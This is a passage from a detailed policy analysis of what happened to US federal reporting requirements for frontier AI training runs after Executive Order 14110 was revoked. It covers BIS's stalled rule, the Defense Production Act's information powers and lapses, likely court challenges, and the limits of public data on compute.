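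Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, was less worried. She argued that agencies had finished their reports and anyone could build on them, so "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". This was largely true of the studies and guidelines, but much less true of reporting, which Biden had wanted "on an ongoing basis". A study of AI in the workplace is still useful after the order is revoked, but officials who stop collecting reports won't learn about the next training run.

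One critic of Biden's order wanted to keep something like its reporting requirement. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told the Washington Examiner that the order had created vague and burdensome rules and that regulating AI as a category was premature. But he thought national security required the government to have some "basic monitoring and oversight capacity" for the leading AI companies. BIS had defended its rule on similar grounds, so the disagreement over reporting was not strictly partisan.

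### What ended on 20 January

The revocation released the Secretary of Commerce from section 4.2(a), so Commerce no longer had to collect reports, update the compute thresholds or finish a rule. The interim thresholds ended because they existed only in the order. The revocation also ended the order's instruction to write rules on foreign customers who rent American computers to train large models.

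Companies probably noticed less of a change. The only collection BIS has described publicly is the 2024 survey, which companies had finished months before the revocation. The AP wrote that the requirement to share details of powerful models was "still in effect until Monday", and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the move "immediately halts" key requirements for developers. Both are right that Biden's instruction had been in force, but they could give the impression that companies were regularly filing reports. A developer releasing a model on 19 January 2025 would have had to report to the government only if BIS had privately asked it for updates. The AP acknowledged that little was known about how these exchanges worked.

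### What revocation left in place

**The proposed rule.** BIS had proposed the rule in its own name, and withdrawing it was a separate decision for BIS. Trump did not mention the proposal in either order, so it was still pending on 21 January, although Commerce had lost its main reason to finish it. The IAPP reported that proposed rulemaking had "halted" as of 20 January. Officials may well have stopped work by then, but an agency can resume a halted proposal, whereas it would generally have to propose a withdrawn rule again.

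Trump also told agencies that day to consider delaying published rules by 60 days or more, as Axios (2025) reported. This had little effect on the reporting rule, which was still a proposal and had no starting date to delay.

The companies' survey answers stayed with BIS. Trump did not tell the Commerce Department to delete or return them. The legal limits on publishing them come from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so companies kept that protection after Biden's order ended.

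The Defense Production Act remained in force because a president cannot repeal an act of Congress. Both of Trump's orders also included a standard clause stating that nothing in them should "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to a department. Commerce therefore kept whatever power it had to send AI companies another survey, but it was no longer under a presidential order to do so.

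The review that Trump ordered on 23 January could go further than the revocation. The reviewers could tell BIS to suspend or rescind its proposed rule, because BIS had written it to carry out Executive Order 14110. They could do less about the survey, because companies had already returned it. Companies also had little use for the temporary exemptions, since a proposed rule does not bind anyone.

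Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) that it was unclear whether the revocation affected final rules based partly on Biden's order, such as Commerce's new controls on exports of AI chips. A final rule normally binds companies until the agency changes it, even if the president has revoked the order that prompted it. If BIS had finalized the reporting rule in December 2024 and it had taken effect, the revocation alone would probably not have ended quarterly reporting. Officials would have had to suspend or repeal the rule, explain why and perhaps defend the decision in court. Because BIS had not finalized the rule, the new administration could end the plan for regular reporting by taking no action.

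### Biden's AI measures that survived the first week

Trump left several of Biden's other AI measures off his list of 78 revocations. The four below outlasted Executive Order 14110, but he or his officials later changed or replaced them all.

| Measure | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Testing and guidance on advanced AI, within Commerce | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
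| Executive Order 14141, 14 January 2025 | Federal land and support for AI data centres | Revoked on 23 July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14144, January 2025 | Cybersecurity, including research on AI | Amended in June 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI (NSM-25), 24 October 2024 | AI in defence and intelligence | Replaced on 5 June 2026 |

Revoking the order did not close the AI Safety Institute, because Biden had not named the institute in the order. The Washington Examiner credited the order with creating the institute, but Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, more accurately described it as "created in the wake of" the order in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025). When senators asked Howard Lutnick about the institute at his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary, he spoke favourably of AI standards and compared them to the department's work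 on cybersecurity. The institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025, which the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an online guide, describes as part of a shift towards standards, national security and competitiveness. It has continued to test models with developers' agreement.

*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (Wiley Rein, 2025) confirmed that Biden's two orders from January 2025 were still intact on 22 January. One of them, on infrastructure, told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Trump did not seem familiar with that order at a press conference on 21 January, the AP reported, but he said he would not rescind it: "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like." He revoked it six months later through Executive Order 14318, according to Counsel Stack's notes.

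In the cybersecurity order, Biden set up research on using AI to defend computer systems and on designing secure AI systems. Trump kept the order but cut and rewrote parts of it in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306.

**The national security memorandum.** Executive Order 14110 had required Biden's national security memorandum on AI, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum stayed in force after Trump revoked the order because he had to rescind it separately. His national security adviser's recommendations on Biden's memoranda were due by March 2025, but Trump did not replace this one until he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, more than 16 months after the revocation. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the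 White House criticised the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

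## What became of the pending rule and the data already collected?

By early December 2026, more than two years after publishing its proposed reporting rule, BIS seems to have neither finalized nor withdrawn it. The proposal bound nobody, and the Trump administration had probably abandoned it without saying so. It is harder to tell what officials have done with the answers to the 2024 survey, because a statute keeps those answers from the public.

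### The rule after January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) has the identification number RIN 0694-AJ55. A federal rule keeps the same number from its first appearance in the government's plans to its final text. If BIS had finished or withdrawn the rule, its Federal Register notice would normally include that number. Anyone can read the public comments from autumn 2024 in a separate file, docket BIS-2024-0047.

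After the revocation, the rule reappeared in the Spring 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda, published in September 2025. The Agenda is a periodic public list of rules that agencies are working on. Agencies contribute to it under Executive Order 12866 and the Regulatory Flexibility Act, according to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025). A copy of the BIS entries in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* lists the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage", with no target date. Agencies use that heading when they expect their next step to be a final rule or another final action. The entry lacks the asterisk that marks new items, so BIS had carried it over from an earlier edition.

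BIS was probably not preparing to finish the rule eight months after Trump revoked the order behind it, although that is the literal meaning of the entry. An agency does not have to act on what it lists, and an old entry can remain because nobody removes it. Officials had certainly looked at some of BIS's AI rules, because the same list includes an entry for rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden measure on exports of chips and models. But that rule was already law and companies had been about to start complying with it, whereas the administration could leave the reporting proposal alone without consequence.

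BIS's target dates are not much of a guide either. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed the dates in the Spring 2025 agenda next to earlier ones, and in its summary of the 2026 edition several of the same rules were still on the way:

| BIS rule | Earlier target | Target in Spring 2025 agenda | In the 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler terms for the "strategic trade authorization" export exception | July 2024 | August 2025 | Expected within a year |
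| Limits on Americans' support for certain foreign military and intelligence bodies | July 2024 | August 2025 | Expected within a year |
| Clearer export controls on radiation-hardened chips | January 2025 | December 2025 | Expected within a year |

Even rules that the administration wanted did not go as planned. In the Spring 2025 agenda, BIS hoped to propose a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule by August. It sent a final rule with much the same aim to the White House on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, its part of the 2026 agenda, listed the replacement among BIS's most important actions, as RIN 0694-AJ90. BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, but through a rule with a different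 number, RIN 0694-AK50. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed that rule.

The 2026 edition is a little more evidence that the reporting rule has been abandoned. It covers the 12 months from 1 November 2025, according to the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), but MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) dates BIS's submission to July 2026, more than eight months into that period. The department named three priorities for BIS: AI export controls, copper tariffs and drone exports. It also mentioned planned changes to the industrial-base regulations, which the reporting rule would have amended, but the only example it gave was the copper process.

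A rule can be missing from a list of priorities and still be on the full agenda, though. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary does not list the reporting rule as near-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn. But the firm summarises only rules that affect international trade, and it also omitted the reporting rule from its Spring 2025 summary, even though the rule was on BIS's list at the time. The 2026 omission therefore doesn't show whether BIS kept the rule on its agenda.

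The Department of Commerce statement describes the department's consultation with the public as "consistent with Executive Order 14094", a Biden order on regulatory review. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, in the same list of 78 revocations as Executive Order 14110. Officials overlooked this in a statement of their own priorities, so they could easily have left an abandoned rule on a much longer list.

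BIS also had some reason not to withdraw the rule formally, since by leaving it pending, the agency kept its options open and avoided publishing a notice that might have drawn criticism.

### A rule that cites a revoked order

BIS cited the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 and Executive Order 14110 as authority for its proposal, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13603 in 2012 to delegate many of the president's powers under the act to department heads, and Trump did not revoke that order.

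Losing one of its three cited authorities does not void the proposal. BIS could delete the citation and rely on the other two, provided the act authorizes a rule this broad. The thresholds would also remain, because BIS wrote them into the proposed rule itself.

The citation still matters in practice because it brings the rule within the review that Trump ordered on 23 January 2025. BIS would also need to rewrite its explanation of the rule. It could repeat its argument about the defence industry's needs, but it had also presented the rule as carrying out Biden's instruction, and Trump's instructions are close to the opposite.

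The age of the public comments would also be a problem. In September and October 2024, companies commented on a proposed quarterly reporting requirement backed by Biden's order. If BIS issued a final rule years later with a new justification, a company could argue in court that it never had a fair chance to respond. A cautious agency would ask for comments again and so lose much of the advantage of keeping the old proposal.

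### Who may see the survey answers

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars the disclosure of survey answers that the president deems confidential or that the company supplying them asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Under its regulation 15 CFR 702.3, BIS applies this protection to answers to its surveys by default.

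The exception is quite narrow. Suppose a developer admitted in the survey that it guarded its model weights badly. To publish this, an official would need to argue that secrecy was itself harming national defence, perhaps because military contractors were about to build the model into their products. It would not be enough that the developer's customers would want to know. Since presidents have delegated many of their powers under the act, a senior Commerce official could probably make that decision without asking Trump.

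It is less clear how widely BIS can share the answers within the government. Section 705(d) has no separate exception for other agencies or for Congress. BIS could reasonably argue that giving the answers to CAISI is not disclosure, because both belong to the Commerce Department. That argument is harder to make for an intelligence agency, although BIS collected the answers for national defence. If a congressional committee asked for them, Commerce could not use the Freedom of Information Act to withhold them, but it might still cite section 705(d) and offer a private briefing or a summary that names no company.

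Members of the public have a much weaker claim. The Freedom of Information Act exempts records that another statute specifically protects, and BIS reads section 705(d) as such a statute. A separate exemption covers confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this includes information that a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Training plans and descriptions of security would very likely qualify. Aaron Holmes requested the companies' submissions in July 2024, but the law probably protected them, and he sent the request to NIST, which had not run the survey.

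A request for the blank questionnaire would be more likely to succeed. Section 705(d) protects information that the government obtains from companies, but BIS wrote the questions itself. The questionnaire would show whether BIS asked for later updates, whether it covered computing clusters, and how it dealt with models below the reporting threshold, without revealing anything about a particular company.

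The answers BIS collected are federal records, so it cannot delete them just because the order was revoked. Under federal records laws, an agency may destroy records only according to a schedule that the National Archives has approved. A schedule sets how long an agency must keep a type of record and whether the Archives eventually receives it. The period varies, so BIS could have lawfully discarded some of the material if a short schedule applied, or it might have to keep it for decades.

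These laws limit what BIS may do with the answers, but it is unclear whether BIS still has all of them, whether CAISI or the intelligence agencies received copies, and whether anyone has consulted the answers since the revocation.

The answers have lost much of their value for policy. A training run that a company was planning in early 2024 would have finished long ago, and BIS never got the quarterly reports that would have kept the information current. But data centre locations don't change, and a description of how a company protects its model weights may remain accurate for years, so the answers could still be worth stealing.

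### Three other Commerce measures

Commerce also wrote three rules on cloud computing, model weights and access to chips that cover some of the same companies and machines. All three mainly concern foreigners and would reveal little about an American company training a model in the United States.

Commerce proposed the cloud-customer rule on 29 January 2024, three days after BIS issued the AI survey, and had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order. Under the proposal, American companies that rent out computing power would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

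The identity checks come from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The instruction about AI training came from Biden's order. The revocation therefore removed the main reason for the training reports but not for the identity checks. (The cloud computing rule in the Spring 2025 agenda is a different one, about services supplied by companies with ties to foreign adversaries.)

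Of the three measures, this one would give the federal government the most information about training inside the United States, since foreign companies can rent machines there. But cloud providers would not have to report the same training runs by American developers.

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also created a control on model weights, numbered 4E091 in BIS's classification. The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country unless an exception applied. BIS would normally have refused the licence, except for exports to a short list of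 allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom.

The AI Diffusion Rule used the same figure as Biden's reporting requirement, but applied it differently. The reporting rule would have required a company to notify BIS of a planned run, wherever it intended to keep the model, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence only when the company had weights and wanted to send them abroad. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in Texas, kept the weights there and served customers over the internet would not have needed to export the weights, so BIS might never have received an application.

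BIS announced in May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It compared the case with a decision by the National Credit Union Administration to stop making some credit unions report their income from overdraft fees.

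Finalizing the AI reporting rule in 2024 probably would not have saved it. The duty to report would have outlasted Biden's order, but BIS could have announced that it would not enforce the rule and left it unenforced for 18 months, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Some careful companies might have kept reporting, but others would probably have stopped on the day of the announcement.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

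BIS carried out that rescission in a new rule on remote access to chips. The rule is meant to stop companies based in China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes from renting computing power abroad that they could not buy directly. Suppliers and data-centre operators need a licence if advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

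TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number that it processes. For an A100 working with 16-bit numbers, the TPP is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

About 2,400 of these chips reach the limit of 12 million. Under Biden's order, a cluster needed about 320,500 at the same precision before anyone had to report it, more than 130 times as many. The new measure also avoids the order's ambiguity about precision, because a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits has the same TPP at either precision.

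BIS therefore set a very low limit, but only for certain customers and for hardware outside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the licence requirement as covering exports to any foreign country and later changes in how a data centre abroad uses the chips. If a Chinese company rents 2,500 A100s in Malaysia, somebody needs a licence, even though those chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. An American developer that trains on 300,000 chips in Texas has nothing to report under the rule. Neither, it seems, does a Texas data centre that rents its machines to the Chinese company, because no chips leave the country.

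BIS will learn more about American companies' computing power abroad. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American parent if the supplier reports the shipments every month. The National Law Review lists what a supplier must include: the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. If an American developer builds a large data centre in Malaysia, BIS should be able to estimate its computing power from these reports, but the supplier does not have to say whether the developer is training a model there.

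## Can the government still compel these reports under the Defense Production Act?

As of early December 2026, BIS can still order AI companies to answer questions under the Defense Production Act, but that power expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. The scope of the power is less certain. A survey of who is training large models and where would be fairly easy to defend in court, but a company could mount a stronger challenge to a permanent duty to hand over safety-test results.

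### What section 705 allows

Section 705(a) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from "any person". He may inspect people's books and premises, take sworn testimony, and require people to keep records and file reports. The main limit in the text, which BIS quotes in the Federal Register, is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the Act. The power expressly includes gathering information for "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defence.

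The section also sets two conditions for using the power. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and the government must check that no other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If someone ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. The fine alone would do little to deter a large AI company, but the risk of a criminal conviction is a stronger reason to comply. BIS estimated that complying with its reporting rule would have cost each of 15 companies about $19,000 a year, nearly twice the maximum fine. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would raise that maximum to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

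Congress gave these powers to the president, and Barack Obama delegated the information power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 in 2012. The department then delegated it to BIS. This delegation did not depend on Biden's order, so it survived the revocation. Trump could revoke Obama's order too, but BIS would then lose its authority to survey any industry unless he replaced the order.

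### Ordinary surveys for comparison

BIS and the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) announced a more typical survey in November 2026. They plan to question about 500 organisations involved in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, according to a department release carried by Newsroom America. They want to know how cost, delays and the process of qualifying parts for use are holding the technology back in the defence industry.

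The subject fits section 705 easily because the officials are asking why American manufacturers cannot supply more of what the armed forces need. They can also combine 500 sets of answers into general findings without losing much. In a survey announced a month before the AI survey, Commerce similarly asked where American companies were buying older computer chips.

An AI survey modeled on Biden's order has far fewer recipients and asks about individual products. Most of the legal doubts come from these differences.

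### The expiry date

Congress has never made the whole Act permanent. It has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Four sections never expire, including the one under which the government reviews foreign investments. The Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among them.

The Act lapsed after 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it in November. Congress has since extended it twice. The first extension was in the annual defence act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The second was in section 2004 of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

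| Law extending the Act | Enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37 | November 2025, after a lapse of about six weeks | 30 January 2026 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Some members of Congress wanted a longer extension. H.R. 7688 would keep the Act in force until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it still had no Senate companion by mid-August. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed the same expiry date. In September, Congress extended the Act for only another ten weeks.

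The next extension will probably also depend on a funding law. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another stopgap, perhaps lasting into January or March 2027, among the most likely outcomes. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on overall spending in early December.

If the Act lapses again, BIS will not be able to issue a new compulsory survey until Congress restores the Act, though it can still ask companies to answer voluntarily. It is less clear whether companies would have to answer a survey they had already received. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* looked at a similar problem during the 2025 lapse and concluded that agencies could not award new "rated" contracts, which companies must put ahead of other work, but that a clause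 in the Act allowed agencies to carry out contracts they had already awarded.

BIS could try the same argument for a survey, but the clause protects obligations that someone has "entered into", which describes a contract better than a compulsory questionnaire. If BIS sent a survey on 7 December 2026 with a 30-day deadline and Congress let the Act lapse four days later, a company that had not answered by 6 January could argue that it had no duty to answer when the reply was due. BIS would probably do better to wait for Congress to renew the Act and then set a new deadline.

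A permanent reporting rule would have had the same weakness. If BIS had finalized its 2024 proposal, companies would have had to send a quarterly email on 15 October 2025, during the lapse.

### What a court would look at

No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 covers AI reports. Companies answered the 2024 survey and BIS never finalized its rule, so there was little to sue over.

A court would probably start from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require special reports from companies. The Court asked whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was definite enough, and the information was reasonably relevant. Agencies usually pass this test. A company's best argument would be that BIS lacked the authority to require the reports. Whether it did depends on the Act's purpose.

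### Industrial supply or product safety?

The Mercatus Center's argument that Congress meant the Act for boosting production and stockpiling goods can be restated as a legal objection in four steps:

1. Section 705 covers only information that the government needs to administer the Act.
2. The Act is about whether industry can supply what the national defence needs.
3. Red-team results show whether a product is safe, which is a different matter from whether industry can supply it.
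4. BIS therefore cannot use section 705 to demand them.

BIS did not reply to Mercatus directly, but its reasoning in the Federal Register mostly challenges the third step, by treating safety and security as part of supply. It gave a different defence reason for each kind of information:

| Information | BIS's reason for wanting it |
|---|---|
| Companies' training plans and computing clusters | To judge whether defence manufacturers will have enough American models to build into their products |
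| Tests of reliability | To decide where the military can use a model without risking fatal accidents |
| Cybersecurity measures | To know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate a model that the military relies on |
| Red-team results on biological weapons and hacking | To decide whether the defence industry needs investment to counter what adversaries could do with these models |

The first three reasons are fairly convincing. BIS's case for them has probably strengthened since 2024, because the White House complained in June 2026 that Biden's policy had left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers of AI. Officials who want alternatives need to know which other companies can build comparable models.

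The reason for wanting results on biological weapons is weaker. An official may well need to know that a model could help a terrorist, but the connection with industrial supply is indirect. By the same reasoning, BIS could ask chemical companies how easily someone could make a weapon from each of their products. The Act's definition of "national defense" gives BIS some support because it includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. A judge who read that definition generously could accept all four reasons, while a stricter one might allow questions about training plans and clusters but strike out those about misuse.

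Section 705 of the Act does not require an emergency, although the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's complaint about emergency powers assumes that the government should use the Act only in one. Even Title I, which lets the president make companies fill government orders first, currently depends on his own judgement of what the national defence needs. H.R. 7688 would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The Congressional Research Service describes no such limit for the information power, so the foundation's objection is better as an argument about how presidents should behave than as a reading of the law.

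### Can an industry study go on forever?

A company could also object that quarterly reporting is not an "industry study". A study, in the ordinary sense, answers a question about an industry and then ends. BIS proposed to collect reports on individual companies' models for as long as the companies kept training large ones. If section 705 authorized only industry studies, the proposed rule would probably have exceeded that authority, while the 2024 survey would have been easier to defend.

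The statute's wording gives BIS a good answer. Section 705 says the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that they are only one example of what it covers, and the section separately mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping. BIS also described its plan as an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", which it needed to keep its information up to date.

If BIS stops calling the reports a study, it still has to name another task under the Act that they serve. It would also struggle to defend the proposed rule's catch-all category on safety and reliability, because an official is supposed to define the scope of an inquiry in advance. BIS could improve its position by dropping that category.

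If another federal agency or a state regulator already held the same test results, a company could also cite the condition about existing data and argue that BIS should ask there first.

### Does Congress need to say so clearly?

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. A challenger could argue that federal control of advanced AI is such a question, and that the Act's information section is not clear enough because it covers information gathering in general terms and does not mention AI. Adam Thierer made a political version of this argument when he criticized lawmaking by executive decree.

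The strength of the objection depends largely on how a court describes the reporting requirement. In the 2022 case, the Environmental Protection Agency claimed the power to change how the country generated its electricity. BIS proposed to collect reports from at most 15 companies and could not have stopped any of them from training or releasing a model. Congress also clearly stated in section 705 that the government may compel people to file reports. Described this way, the requirement looks different enough from the 2022 case that the objection seems weak. The objection would be stronger if officials used the reports to pressure companies into changing their models, because reporting would then start to look like regulation.

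However, BIS could not expect courts to defer to its interpretation of ambiguous wording in the statute, because the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The words "in his discretion" in section 705 still leave the president some room to decide what information he needs, but a judge would decide how much.

H.R. 7688 would not settle the question because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it neither authorizes nor forbids compulsory reports on AI models. The bill would raise the fines, stop the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information, and create a subcommittee on emerging technology that had to consider AI. A company might argue that lawmakers discussed AI and did not grant the power to compel reports, while BIS could reply that they were restricting section 705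 and left this use of it alone. Both arguments are weak because the bill has not become law.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar material. An AI developer could similarly argue that mandatory red-team reports force it to describe its own product as dangerous, in categories the government chose.

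The comparison is not very close. California published the companies' reports, whereas BIS would have kept developers' answers confidential. Whether a post counts as hate speech is also a matter of opinion, unlike the number of software flaws a model found in a test. Governments routinely require factual reports, including tax returns and records of workplace injuries. The free-speech objection would be strongest if BIS asked developers for their opinion of a model's risks, and it would do very little to protect a company that did not want to reveal where its computing clusters were.

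### Four routes to new reporting

A new survey would be the quickest route. Commerce would need the Act to be in force, a defined purpose, a list of companies and the White House budget office's approval to collect the information, which BIS's standing approval may already cover. It would not legally need a new executive order, though the department seems very unlikely to send AI companies such a survey against Trump's wishes. BIS could reduce the legal risk by asking mainly about training plans, computing clusters and security. Like the 2024 survey, a new one would cover only a single point in time and could miss a company that BIS did not know about.

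Without asking Congress, the president could sign a new executive order telling Commerce what to collect and how often, but he would still need section 705 or another statute, such as the export-control laws, to bind companies. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a working group on AI, said companies had a national security duty to report and fix security incidents, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed Axios coverage. The article mentions no penalty or means of enforcement. A White House statement cannot create a legal duty by itself, but Trump could tell BIS to demand the same information under section 705. A later president could cancel that instruction as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

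Finalizing a rule would take longer, because BIS would have to rewrite its justification and probably ask for public comments again, for which the Act requires at least 30 days. BIS would then get regular reports from any company that crossed the threshold, and the requirement would be harder to revoke than an executive order. But companies would also have a specific rule to challenge in court, and whenever the Act lapsed, it would be unclear whether they still had to report.

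Congress could answer most of the legal objections by passing a statute that specified the models covered, the reports required and the agency in charge. It could also put the reporting requirement in a law separate from the Defense Production Act, so that reporting would not stop whenever the Act lapsed. Only the free-speech objection would remain, because the First Amendment also applies to Congress.

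The statute would need votes from both parties or Trump's support, and probably both. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That leaves them four votes short of the 60 they would normally need to end debate on a Senate bill, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

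## What can the federal government no longer see?

The federal government has never received regular reports on large AI training runs. BIS sent out one survey in 2024 and did not finish its rule requiring quarterly reports, so when Trump revoked Biden's order, officials mainly lost the prospect of regular reports. Those reports would have had some value, because researchers can work out roughly where the largest computing clusters are from satellite images and building permits, but they learn very little about training runs, the protection of model weights or unpublished safety tests.

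### A survey that Commerce could repeat

While the Defense Production Act is in force, Commerce could run a new survey to update its 2024 answers. Officials would probably learn more from it than from the first, because companies have since trained models of the size Biden's order was meant to cover.

Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 operations in the dataset behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing. Grok-3's developer, xAI (now called SpaceXAI), released the model in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The general threshold therefore may not have applied to any model released while the order was in force.

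xAI must have done most of Grok-3's training before releasing the model, so the run was probably under way or finished when Trump returned to office. If BIS had put its reporting rule into effect by the end of 2024, xAI's first report would have been due by email on 15 January 2025 and should have included the run. BIS may still have learned of the run through its survey, if xAI received it and was already planning the model in early 2024.

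### What outsiders can find out instead

The table compares the reports BIS proposed to require with what a well-informed member of the public can find out. Federal testers also see some models before release, by agreement with the developers.

| Subject | What BIS would have received | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Notice of runs above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months | Hints from companies, and the construction of data centres that could be used for training |
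| Runs under way | A quarterly notice, then answers about the run and its security | Almost nothing until the company announces a model |
| Model weights | Who owns them, who holds them and how they are protected | General statements by developers, which outsiders cannot check |
| Test results | Results of relevant red-team tests, including tests of unreleased models | Whatever the developer decides to publish |
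| Computing clusters | Notice of each new cluster, and answers to any questions BIS asked about it | The location of most very large sites and an estimate of their size |

Advance notice of training runs is the hardest item to replace. Outsiders can forecast computing capacity much more than six months ahead. In its June 2026 table of data centres, Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by January 2028. But outsiders can't tell from a building under construction which model a company will train there, or whether it will train one at all. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once or serve several customers. The owner may also not be the user. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 site, but the June table lists its user as Anthropic,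 a competitor.

It is also hard to tell when a training run is under way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, but its figures are company totals that combine training, research and answering customers' questions. A company's total doesn't reveal its largest run, because most R&D computing power is used for other work, including experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

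A reportable run has also become quick. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold would need about a month for one, but far larger sites now exist. Meta's Prometheus site had the power of about 760,000 H100s in late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the whole site, at 40% of its peak, would need:

10^26 ÷ (760,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 330,000 seconds, or just under four days

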